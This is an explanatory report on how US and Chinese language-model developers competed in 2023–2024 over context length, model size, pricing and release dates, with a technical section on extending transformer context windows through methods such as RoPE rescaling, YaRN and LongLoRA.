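# US and Chinese language-model developers in 2023–2024: competition over context length, model size and release

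## The developers, their models and the terms of comparison

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI, a start-up in San Francisco, put such a model on the web as a free chatbot, ChatGPT, which had 100 million monthly users within two months. The underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year (OpenAI, 2022).

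Over the next two years, firms, start-ups and university groups in the United States and China released dozens of rivals. They competed on quality and on three numbers that are easier to put in a headline but also easy to misread: how much text a model could take in, how large it was, and how it scored against GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

### What the numbers count

Language models read and write tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens come to about 75 English words, but the ratio differs in other languages, and two models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. This matters particularly for Chinese, because some Chinese developers stated their limits in characters, and the conversion to tokens depends on the model.

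The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. These tokens include the question, any accompanying document, the conversation so far and the answer as the model writes it. Early ChatGPT had a window of about 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 words. OpenAI gave GPT-4's window as 8,192 tokens and offered limited access to a version with 32,768.

Anthropic, a San Francisco start-up and OpenAI's closest rival, raised the context window of its model, Claude, from 9,000 tokens to 100,000 in 2023. The new window could hold all of F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby*, which Anthropic counted at 72,000 tokens in *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023). That is nearly nine times what the standard GPT-4 could hold and more than twice what the larger version could. As a demonstration, Anthropic changed one line of the novel to make the narrator a software engineer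 at Anthropic, and asked Claude what was different. Claude answered correctly in 22 seconds, but a machine-learning job is easy to spot in a novel set in the 1920s. This report therefore distinguishes the advertised context, the length a developer states, from the usable context, the length at which the model still answers accurately.

Page counts are a worse unit than tokens for comparing context lengths. OpenAI equated its 32,768 tokens with about 50 pages, or roughly 650 tokens a page. The programmer and blogger Willison, in *Introducing Claude 2.1*, equated 100,000 tokens with about 300 pages, or 330 tokens a page. Comparing two models by page count could therefore introduce an error of a factor of two.

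A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At two bytes each they fill 350 gigabytes, so holding the model takes five processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A larger number of parameters does not guarantee a better model. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which was trained on only 300 billion tokens with broadly similar compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its total is not directly comparable with that of a dense model, which uses all of them for every token.

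In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's parameter count, its training compute and the make-up of its training data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". If a rival advertised a model with a trillion parameters, no one outside OpenAI could therefore confirm whether it was larger than GPT-4.

OpenAI did publish scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. The most quoted benchmark of the period, MMLU, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with four options each, so blind guessing earns about 25%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-3.5 70.0%. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on exams meant for people, but the results were too uneven for "human-level" to describe them all. GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated US bar exam, while its rating on Codeforces, a site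 for programming contests, was below the 5th percentile.

Scores also depend on how the tester prompts the model. OpenAI showed the model five worked examples before each MMLU question but none before a set of Python exercises. Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or close copies of them in the training data, can also affect scores. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally been included in GPT-4's training set, and dropped the benchmark from its results. It had deliberately included part of the practice material for another benchmark, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and disclosed this next to the score of 92.0%. Readers of other developers' launch posts often could not tell whether anyone had checked for contamination.

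The last term is open weights. Weights are a model's parameters, and an open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, though its training data may still be secret and its licence may restrict commercial use. Open weights greatly changed who could compete. Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave approved researchers its LLaMA models in February 2023, and the weights soon leaked publicly. By mid-March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University had made *Alpaca* by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA, which had 7 billion parameters, on 52,000 example instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. This cost under $600, and in their preliminary tests Alpaca behaved much like the OpenAI model. They later took the public demonstration down, citing hosting costs and weak content filters.

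### The competitors

Among the large American firms, Google had the longest research record and responded to ChatGPT with its PaLM 2 and Gemini models. Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI and sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, while its own researchers developed the Phi series of small models, which had 1.3 to 14 billion parameters. Meta released its model weights for free. Amazon invested in Anthropic and launched its own Nova models in December 2024.

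The two leading start-ups were OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Elon Musk's xAI joined them in 2023 with a model named Grok. The start-ups' money and computers came largely from the big firms, so the term "start-up" is a poor guide to their resources.

American universities could not pay for training runs on that scale, but they contributed cheap adaptations of existing models and, more lastingly, ways to measure models. A group centred on the University of California, Berkeley spent about $300 to make Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter adaptation of LLaMA, using 70,000 conversations that users had shared. The same group set up Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, planned to build models for science on its Aurora supercomputer.

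More large firms competed in China, and they came from more varied businesses. Baidu, which runs the country's main search engine, was the first of them to show a chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud computing company, develops the Qwen models, many of which have open weights. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, develops Hunyuan. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, develops Doubao, and the telecoms manufacturer Huawei develops PanGu. SenseTime started in face recognition and iFlytek in speech recognition.

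The Chinese start-ups Moonshot AI (whose chatbot is Kimi), StepFun, Baichuan, 01.AI and DeepSeek were all founded in 2023. Zhipu and MiniMax are a little older. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, founded 01.AI, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Here too, big firms backed the start-ups. Tencent invested in Zhipu, for instance, and Alibaba in Moonshot.

In China, public institutions had closer ties to the companies than in the United States. Zhipu came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the two developed the GLM models together. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory, both with government support, trained and released their own models.

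### Two years of releases

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, keeps a list of context windows that covers many of the models below. The list dates particular versions of a model, so GPT-4 appears under June 2023, three months after its first release. Windows are in tokens unless marked otherwise in the table, and most are rounded to the nearest thousand.

| Date | Model | Developer | Country | Stated context window | Stated size (parameters) |
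|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | OpenAI | US | about 4,000 | undisclosed |
| Feb 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | US | 2,000 | 65 billion |
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | US | 8,192; 32,768 in limited access | undisclosed |
| Mar 2023 | ChatGLM-6B | Tsinghua and Zhipu | China | 2,000 | 6 billion |
| Mar 2023 | Ernie Bot | Baidu | China | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| May 2023 | Claude, 100K version | Anthropic | US | 100,000 | undisclosed |
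| Jul 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | US | 4,000 | 70 billion |
| Oct 2023 | Kimi Chat | Moonshot | China | about 200,000 Chinese characters | undisclosed |
| Nov 2023 | Grok-1 | xAI | US | 8,192 | 314 billion |
| Nov 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | US | 128,000 | undisclosed |
| Nov 2023 | Claude 2.1 | Anthropic | US | 200,000 | undisclosed |
| Nov 2023 | Yi-34B | 01.AI | China | 32,000 | 34 billion |
| Nov 2023 | DeepSeek LLM | DeepSeek | China | 4,000 | 67 billion |
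| Feb 2024 | Qwen1.5-72B | Alibaba | China | 32,000 | 72 billion |
| Feb 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | US | 1 million in preview; 2 million in May | undisclosed |
| Mar 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | US | 200,000 | undisclosed |
| Apr 2024 | abab 6.5 | MiniMax | China | 200,000 | "a trillion" |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | China | 128,000 | 236 billion in total |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | US | 128,000 | undisclosed |
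| Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | US | 128,000 | 405 billion |
| Nov 2024 | Qwen-Turbo | Alibaba | China | 1 million | undisclosed |
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | China | 128,000 | 671 billion in total |

The longest stated context window grew about 250-fold in the fifteen months between the release of ChatGPT and the preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the second half of 2024, according to Epoch AI's list, new US and Chinese models typically had windows of 128,000 tokens, and only a few Google and Alibaba models had million-token windows.

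Whether a model's size is known depends less on the developer's nationality than on its release policy. Developers published the weights of nearly every model with a definite parameter count, so anyone can download the weights and count them. The exception is MiniMax, which gave a round figure of one trillion parameters but did not release the model's weights.

### Two markets

The American and Chinese services were never alternatives for most of their customers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their chatbots in China. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* includes Taiwan but not mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao.

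Although OpenAI was officially absent from China, many Chinese developers reached its tools through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024). In June 2024 OpenAI told them that it would start enforcing its policy. *US’ OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China* (Shi, 2024) reported that from 9 July the company would block traffic to its programming interface from everywhere outside its list of 188 supported countries and regions. OpenAI gave no clear reason for the timing. Alibaba and Zhipu posted notices inviting the affected developers to switch to their models, so at least some Chinese firms saw OpenAI as a competitor for customers in China.

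Microsoft still sold OpenAI's models, including GPT-4o, to customers in mainland China through Azure. Yicai Global's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China* called this the sole compliant channel left after July. That October, Microsoft closed the service to individuals but kept it open to companies. It told customers the change was "due to local regulatory requirements", according to Feng's *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China*.

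A programmer in Shenzhen could download and run Llama 2, and one in California could do the same with Qwen or DeepSeek, without needing permission to open an account. Research papers were just as freely available in both countries, so developers could study and build on each other's open models. But an ordinary user in Beijing had no simple, official way to check a claim that a new Chinese chatbot had caught up with GPT-4 by asking both the same question.

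## How one developer's release drew answers from its rivals

Although the two markets were largely separate, developers in both countries saw each other's announcements within minutes. The usual sequence began when one developer announced a model. Over the next few days, users posted their conversations with it, journalists compared it with the previous favourite, and investors bought or sold shares. Managers at a rival then looked for something they could change soon, such as a price, a feature or the date of an event, and their announcement of the change started another round of comparisons.

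Managers had a reason to hurry. Public perception of the race often swings towards whichever company most recently released a flashy model, according to Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026).

A company can cut a price in an afternoon or add a chat window to an existing model in a couple of weeks, but a new model takes much longer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and needed another seven months to release it. When two large new models come out within a month of each other, work on the second almost certainly began before the first appeared. The earlier launch may have changed the later one's date, price or packaging, but it is very unlikely to be why the later model was built. Good evidence that a developer changed its launch in response would be an internal message, a manager's own account or a date that moved. Close release dates are weak evidence, since rival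 companies also attend the same conferences and wait for the same regulators.

### ChatGPT, Bard and Bing

ChatGPT may have been OpenAI's answer to a chatbot that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude in early 2022 but held it back to do safety research. OpenAI had considered launching its own assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to release one as fast as possible. This account comes from four people familiar with the matter, whom Reuters interviewed for a 2026 article that Inside Retail reprinted.

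Kevin Roose of The New York Times had told much the same story in a February 2023 column, which the blogger Tony (2023) reposted in full in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*. In Roose's version, some OpenAI executives feared that unnamed rivals would upstage them before GPT-4 was ready, and they also wanted feedback from users. Thirteen days later, staff released ChatGPT by updating an unreleased chatbot that ran on an improved GPT-3. Both accounts depend on anonymous insiders, possibly some of the same ones, and only the later account names Anthropic. In both, OpenAI brought the launch forward because it was worried about competitors.

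Google declared a "code red", and an internal memo asked one of its AI teams to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", Fortune (2023) reported, citing CNBC. According to Quartz, which summarised a later Wired investigation, Google gave the team 100 days to respond.

On 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release, Google's chief executive introduced the chatbot Bard. Pichai (2023) explained in *An important next step on our AI journey* that Google was opening Bard to selected testers first and that it ran on a small version of LaMDA, a language model the company had unveiled two years earlier. The next day, Microsoft presented a version of its search engine Bing with ChatGPT-like technology. Google held another event in Paris on 8 February.

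It is less clear which company was responding to the other that week. Microsoft's event was known in advance. On 6 February, the day Google announced Bard, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft Fire Next Shots in AI Chatbot Showdown* (2023) discussed what Microsoft would probably show, and some users had already glimpsed the new Bing. Google may have chosen that date to announce first, but this is a guess based on the timing. Bing chat cannot have been a response to Bard, since Microsoft had evidently already built it. Microsoft did want Google to react, though. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer that he hoped Google would come out and show it could dance. "And I want people to know that we made them dance," he added, in remarks that Fortune (2023) quoted.

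Google's introduction of its chatbot, Bard, went badly. An advertisement showed Bard crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which an earlier telescope had taken. In Paris, a presenter had forgotten the phone needed for a demonstration. On 8 February, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by nearly 9% at one point and the company lost $100 billion in market value, while Microsoft's shares rose by about 3% before losing some of that gain, according to a Reuters report in The Star (2023). The report attributed Alphabet's fall to the error, a dull event and a more general worry that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. On an internal forum, Google employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched", according to Today's General Counsel's *Google Employees Call Rushed Announcement of Its Chat GTP Competitor “Un-Googlely”*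 (2023).

Microsoft gained less than that week had suggested. By October, Fortune (2023) considered Bing still a minor player in search, and The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023) reported that Nadella was describing his challenge to Google as "exuberance".

Pichai said in 2025 that Google had a chatbot in the works and, even without ChatGPT, would probably have released it "maybe a few months down the line", NDTV reported. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but LaMDA did exist, and Bard ran on it. ChatGPT's success most likely brought Google's launch forward by some months and changed how the company worked. The Information reported that staff learned to work at "Bard speed". Lawyers could review a new feature in a day, and a feature that might once have taken a quarter to prepare took a week.

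The underlying model changed more slowly. Bard still ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA when Google opened it to the public in March 2023, according to Google's *Try Bard and share your feedback*. Google moved Bard to the newer PaLM 2 in May. In December, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, it introduced Gemini, the model family it then built its chatbot around.

### Baidu's Ernie Bot

Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT's success also surprised China's large technology firms, which rushed to catch up. Baidu had been developing its Ernie language models since 2019, so it did not have to build a chatbot from nothing. On 7 February, the day of Microsoft's Bing event, Baidu posted that Ernie Bot was "making significant progress", according to VKTR.

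Baidu presented Ernie Bot in Beijing on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Baidu was responding to ChatGPT. Its plan for a March launch predated GPT-4's release, as Roose had mentioned it on 3 February. Dao Insights' *Baidu stock shares drop following ERNIE chatbot release* quoted Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, conceding that the product was not perfect and saying "we need to launch it today" because of demand in the market. Li did not mention a competitor, but ChatGPT had created most of that demand.

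Li played recorded videos of Ernie Bot discussing a science-fiction novel and solving a logic puzzle, rather than demonstrating it live. Baidu's shares fell by as much as 10% and closed in Hong Kong at HK$125.1, down 6.36%, according to Zou (2023). Taylor (2023), in *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut*, put the loss at $3 billion. The shares later rebounded, Semafor noted. Eleven days after the presentation, Baidu replaced a planned livestream about Ernie with a closed meeting, and the shares dropped by up to 4.5% that morning, Reuters' *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie* reported. In both cases, investors, few of whom could have tried the product, seem to have sold shares because of what Baidu declined to show.

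Baidu changed its presentation accordingly. In October, Li put questions to the new Ernie 4.0 live on stage and claimed that it had caught up with GPT-4, according to Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023). Baidu's shares still fell by about 1.5%.

Between those two events, at the end of August 2023, Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public, and its shares rose by more than 4%. Four other firms, including SenseTime, launched similar services on the same day, according to *AI with Chinese characteristics*. The firms had been waiting for permission, and the Chinese government had just approved its first batch of chatbots for public release, so the shared date isn't evidence of rivalry.

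### The day before Google's conference

OpenAI showed GPT-4o in a live broadcast on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference, I/O. Google had announced the conference date two months earlier, so if either company was reacting to the other, it was OpenAI.

Google's conference largely dictated the deadline for OpenAI's release of GPT-4o, according to insiders cited by Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*. The sources said that OpenAI knew Google would preview a model with similar abilities and wanted to draw attention away from it. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had sometimes delayed launches when safety staff asked for more time, but one source said she told them that this date could not change. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the safety tests began,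 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. The invitation suggests that the company had already fixed the date, but it doesn't show why.

OpenAI denies the account and says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. But in 2025 the family of a teenager who died by suicide sued the company, alleging that Altman had moved the deadline up to compete with Google, as the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. According to PPC Land, the complaint gives the new date as 13 May. The complaint adds little independent support, because it is one side's allegation and may draw on the earlier press reports. The insiders' version is still more convincing than OpenAI's, because several people told parts of it, and it gives a motive and explains why managers would not give way on one particular Monday.

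Pressure from rivals could change only the date of a demonstration. OpenAI had to have GPT-4o before it could decide when to show it, and Google could not have built a talking, seeing assistant overnight to demonstrate on 14 May. The two companies had developed their assistants in parallel. A demonstration is also quicker to produce than a product. OpenAI promised the new voice mode to paying users within weeks, but most of them waited until September. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) observed in *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features* that the sound frequently cut out even in the demonstration.

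OpenAI's GPT-4o announcement more or less worked as a bid for attention. Palazzolo and Huang, in *OpenAI’s Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA ‘Her’*, thought that it might have drawn some attention away from Google. Investors had been watching for a search engine instead. On the Friday before the announcement, OpenAI said that it would not present one, and Google's shares rose slightly on the news.

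A release could be aimed at investors as well as rivals. Four months later, Altman pushed OpenAI's next model, o1, out quickly, largely to prove to potential investors that the company still led the field, a source told Kahn and colleagues. Many of the teams working on the model thought it was not ready.

### The Chinese price war of May 2024

In May 2024, Chinese developers changed their prices several times in about two weeks. DeepSeek started on 6 May with DeepSeek-V2, charging 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. The table gives the developers' announced prices for input.

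| Date in May 2024 | Developer | Model | Price before (yuan per million input tokens) | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2 | new model | 1 |
| 11 | Zhipu | GLM-3-Turbo | 5 | 1 |
| 15 | ByteDance | Doubao Pro, 32,000-token version | new on sale | 0.8 |
| 21 | Alibaba | Qwen-Long | 20 | 0.5 |
| 21 | Baidu | Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | paid | free |
| 22 | Tencent | Hunyuan-lite | 8 | free |

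Alibaba cut the price of Qwen-Long to one-fortieth of what it had been, and Baidu's announcement followed within hours, almost certainly in response. It is a little less certain that the other cuts were reactions, because the cost of running models was falling for everyone and ByteDance needed announcements for its own launch event. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview that July that DeepSeek had simply priced its model slightly above cost and had not expected the response. In his view, Zhipu had discounted only an entry-level model, and ByteDance was the first to really follow DeepSeek, before the other large firms did the same.

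Liang's distinction matters for reading the table because the models that Baidu and Tencent gave away were small ones, and Baidu still charged for Ernie 4.0. Large cloud companies, unlike start-ups that depended on model sales, could also afford to lose money on a cheap model if it brought in customers for their other services. The cuts were real, but headline figures such as "97% cheaper" applied to particular models, not necessarily the best ones.

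The same pressure shifted Baidu's dates the following year. On 13 February 2025, about three and a half weeks after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Baidu promised to make Ernie Bot free for all users from 1 April (Lim, 2025). It then made the service free on 16 March, about eight weeks after R1's release, and on the same day released Ernie X1, a reasoning model that works similarly to R1 (Fortune, 2025). Baidu's move ahead of its own published date is unusually good evidence that something hurried it.

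### A hundred models and one share price

By July 2024 China had more than 200 AI models, according to The Star's *Chinese AI can benefit from bigger models, more data, says startup founder*. People in the industry called the competition the war, or battle, of a hundred models. The drawback, according to ChinaTalk's *Is the Hottest Model in China Any Good?* (2024), was that the country was spreading limited computing power across many companies, each developing a model that nearly matched GPT-4.

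ChatGPT set off the rush to build chatbots. AFP, in The Star's *Chip war and censorship hobble Chinese tech giants in chatbot race* (2023), listed Alibaba, ByteDance, NetEase and the retailer JD.com among the companies that had joined by March 2023. After that, most developers were working on the same thing at the same time rather than reacting to each other's releases. Many also held their announcements for the same event. SenseTime, Alibaba and StepFun all made announcements at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2024, and the conference is enough to explain the timing. Moonshot's Kimi is a better example of one company's success drawing replies, because larger firms quickly responded to it in spring 2024 by advertising longer inputs of their own.

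Developers needed to stand out in this crowded market, and SenseTime gained a lot of market value when it did. In 2023 the company lost 6.49 billion yuan, its revenue fell by 10.6%, a research firm accused it of fabricating revenue, and one of its founders died. In late April 2024 it launched SenseNova 5.0, with a chatbot that it said matched or surpassed GPT-4 Turbo. Its shares rose 172%, from about HK$0.58 on 19 April to HK$1.58 on 3 May.

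Observers and SenseTime's own officials largely credited the launch for the rise in the company's shares. ChinaTalk also offered a longer-term explanation. SenseTime had been moving away from face recognition and surveillance contracts, and its revenue from generative AI had tripled in 2023 to 1.2 billion yuan, about 35% of the total. Weeks before the launch, an article on the Chinese site Sina had argued that investors were overlooking this shift and that the shares were too cheap. On that view, the launch drew attention to a business that was already growing. The two explanations are compatible, and the speed of the rise suggests that the launch at least triggered it. Investors can hardly have evaluated the model carefully, because SenseTime's claim rested on scores it had presented itself.

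SenseTime could not repeat this success with SenseNova 5.5, which it released at the Shanghai conference on 5 July. The company said the model beat GPT-4o on five of eight key measures, but its shares fell by 16% that day, according to Cao and Jiang (2024) in *China’s AI competition deepens as SenseTime, Alibaba claim progress at AI show*.

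## How context windows were lengthened

Lengthening a context window takes more work than cutting prices, because engineers have to change the model or the software that runs it, but it can take far less time than developing a new model. By September 2023, researchers could make the context window of a finished open-weight model 32 times longer with under 400 hours of processor time. Processing long inputs for many customers was harder, because long inputs use a lot of computation and memory.

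### What a long input costs

Nearly all the models in this competition are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer has dozens of layers, and in each one an operation called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. For every token, the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query by the key of each earlier token to get a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and averages the values using those weights. In matrix form, the output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of each query and key. Each layer runs many copies of this operation, called heads, in parallel with different queries and keys.

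Attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. Increasing the input from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens (written as 4K and 128K by developers) makes it 32 times longer and requires 32², or 1,024, times as many comparisons.

The total computation grows more slowly because a model also does a lot of work on each token separately. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* that attention takes up most of the computation in Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 only beyond 49,152 tokens. If attention and the per-token work require equal computation at that length, a 128K input takes roughly 110 times as much computation as a 4K input, not 1,000 times. When the researchers lengthened the training texts from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, training slowed by only about 17%.

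Memory is the other obstacle. A model writes one token at a time, and for each new token it needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. The software keeps them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. According to Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, this saves computation but makes memory the bottleneck, because the processor spends most of its time fetching the cache. The formula for its size is:

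*bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number*

For each token, the cache stores one key and one value per key-value head in every layer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) lists 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128 for the 70-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per number, each token takes 327,680 bytes of cache. A full 128K window takes 43 GB, and a million tokens would take 328 GB. The model's parameters take 140 GB, but all users can share them, while each conversation needs its own cache.

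### Why models failed beyond their training length

Even with unlimited memory, a developer could not simply give a model longer passages than those used in training, because of how transformers represent word order. Attention scores do not depend on the order of the tokens unless the designer adds information about position. Most of the open models used rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen, proposed in 2021. Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA adopted it.

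RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a token at position m, pair j rotates by m × θⱼ, where θⱼ = 10,000^(−2j/d) and j starts at zero. When the model multiplies a query at position m with a key at position n, the positions affect the result only through the distance m − n. With a head size d of 128, the fastest pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens, and the slowest would need about 54,000.

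An encoding that depends only on distance still fails on inputs longer than those used in training. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, tested LLaMA, which Meta had trained on inputs of 2,048 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It was about 7 within the training length but rose above 1,000 beyond it, as high as in an untrained model. Such a model cannot answer a question at token 3,000 even if the relevant passage is at token 2,900.

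The attention score is a sum of many waves of different lengths. Training keeps the sum moderate at distances up to 2,048 tokens but doesn't limit it at longer distances. In one illustration, Chen and colleagues fitted a curve that stayed between about −1 and 1 within the training range but exceeded 8,000 outside it. A single score of that size would take almost all of the attention weight.

Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) added in *YaRN* that the slowest-rotating pairs never complete a turn during training. Over 2,048 tokens, the slowest pair in LLaMA rotates by only about 14 degrees, so a much longer input produces angles absent from training. Further training on longer texts alone lengthened the window very slowly. After more than 10,000 training steps, the effective window that Chen and colleagues measured had grown only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

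### Rescaling the positions

In June 2023, Chen and colleagues at Meta published a simple remedy called position interpolation. They replaced each position m with mL/L′, so that every position in the longer window L′ stayed within the old limit L. To extend a window from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, for example, they gave token 8,000 the position 2,000, and neighbouring tokens were a quarter of a position apart. Rotations work just as well for fractional positions. They also proved a bound on the interpolated scores about 600 times tighter than the bound for positions outside the training range.

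The model still needed some training to adapt to the more closely spaced positions, but 1,000 steps were enough to reach 32,768 tokens. On a collection of books, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had a perplexity of 7.20 with its original window and 6.77 with the longest one, so the additional text improved its predictions. It became slightly worse at some short tasks.

A developer writing as kaiokendev published the same idea in a blog post at about the same time. Another, bloc97, suggested on Reddit that squeezing all the pairs equally was a mistake, since the model uses the fast ones to distinguish neighbouring words. Bloc97 instead raised the base, the number 10,000 in the formula for the angles. For a window s times longer, the new base is 10,000 × s^(d/(d−2)), which leaves the fastest pair unchanged and slows the slowest by the full factor s. By September, according to Peng and colleagues,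 Meta had used this idea in Code Llama and Alibaba had used a variant in Qwen 7B.

The people who made the Reddit proposals then developed YaRN at Nous Research, an open-source AI group, with co-authors from the non-profit EleutherAI and the University of Geneva. YaRN adjusts each pair's speed according to how many turns the pair makes within the original window. In the Llama models, pairs that make more than 32 turns keep their speed, pairs that make less than one turn slow down by the factor s, and those in between get a weighted average of the two speeds. The new speed is (1 − γ)θ/s + γθ, where γ rises from 0 to 1 with the number of turns. YaRN also multiplies the attention scores by (0.1 ln s + 1)², about 1.8 for a 32-fold extension, because Peng and colleagues found that this lowered perplexity.

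"YaRN: Efficient Context Window Extension of Large Language Models" (2023) extended the context window of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 4K to 128K tokens in 600 training steps. This took 384 processor-hours on Nvidia A100s, or two days on a machine with eight of them. Although the training texts were only 64K tokens long, perplexity kept improving up to 128K. The model's MMLU score fell from 43.8% to 41.7%. A company whose model used RoPE could therefore match a rival's longer window within days, at least nominally.

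*LongLoRA* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2023), from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Nvidia, reduced the number of comparisons needed in training, which YaRN had not done. It used Meta's interpolation method for positions but divided each training text into groups and computed attention only within each group. For an 8,192-token text it used four groups of 2,048, which cut the comparisons to a quarter. Information could not pass between these groups, so in half of the attention heads it shifted the boundaries by 1,024 tokens. At 32K tokens, perplexity was 8.04 with full attention, 9.47 with separate groups and 8.08 with shifted groups. The finished model used ordinary full attention.

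LongLoRA also trains only a small part of the model. It builds on LoRA, a method that leaves the large tables of parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to each. LoRA alone did badly on long texts, with a perplexity of at least 11.44 at 32K tokens. This fell to 8.12 when the researchers also trained the layers that convert tokens into numbers and the layers that keep those numbers in range. On one machine with eight A100s, they extended the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 100K tokens and the 70-billion-parameter version to 32K.

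*LongRoPE* (Ding, Zhang et al., February 2024) replaced hand-written scaling rules with an automatic search. It was a Microsoft Research project, with interns from Hangzhou Dianzi University and the University of Science and Technology of China. The search started with the scaling factors from position interpolation, bloc97's method and YaRN, then repeatedly changed them at random, measured perplexity and kept the best sets. It also chose how many tokens at the start of the text should keep their original positions. The researchers trained the models at up to 256K tokens, then used a second search to extend the window eightfold, to 2,048K, without further training. The extended models found a number hidden in filler text more than 90% of the time, though this test is easy compared with most uses of a long document.

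LongRoPE's own results suggest that the choice of scaling rule matters much less once a model has had some training on long texts. At 64K tokens, perplexity before this training was 72.54 with position interpolation, 4.15 with YaRN and 3.22 with the searched factors. After training, it was 2.44, 2.42 and 2.36, respectively.

### Continued training on long documents

Companies with bigger budgets could afford much more of this training. In September 2023 Xiong and colleagues trained Llama 2 on another 400 billion tokens, in sequences of 16,384 or 32,768. They also raised the RoPE base. Meta later used a base of 500,000 in Llama 3, a value Xiong and colleagues had shown to work up to 32,768 tokens. With that base, the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions takes about 2.6 million tokens to complete a turn. On books, the higher base gave a perplexity of 6.323, compared with 6.341 for position interpolation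 and 6.548 for unchanged RoPE. Most of the benefit came from rescaling the positions at all, and the choice between the two methods made very little difference.

According to Peng and colleagues, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model required 64,000 processor hours, more than 160 times as many as their own. In return, Meta got a better model. The 70-billion-parameter version's MMLU score rose from 68.9% to 71.7%, which Xiong and colleagues attributed to the additional computation and the new data. The small version also did better than YaRN's on questions about long texts. Xiong and colleagues found that starting training with short texts and switching to long ones worked about as well as using long texts throughout, and took less computation.

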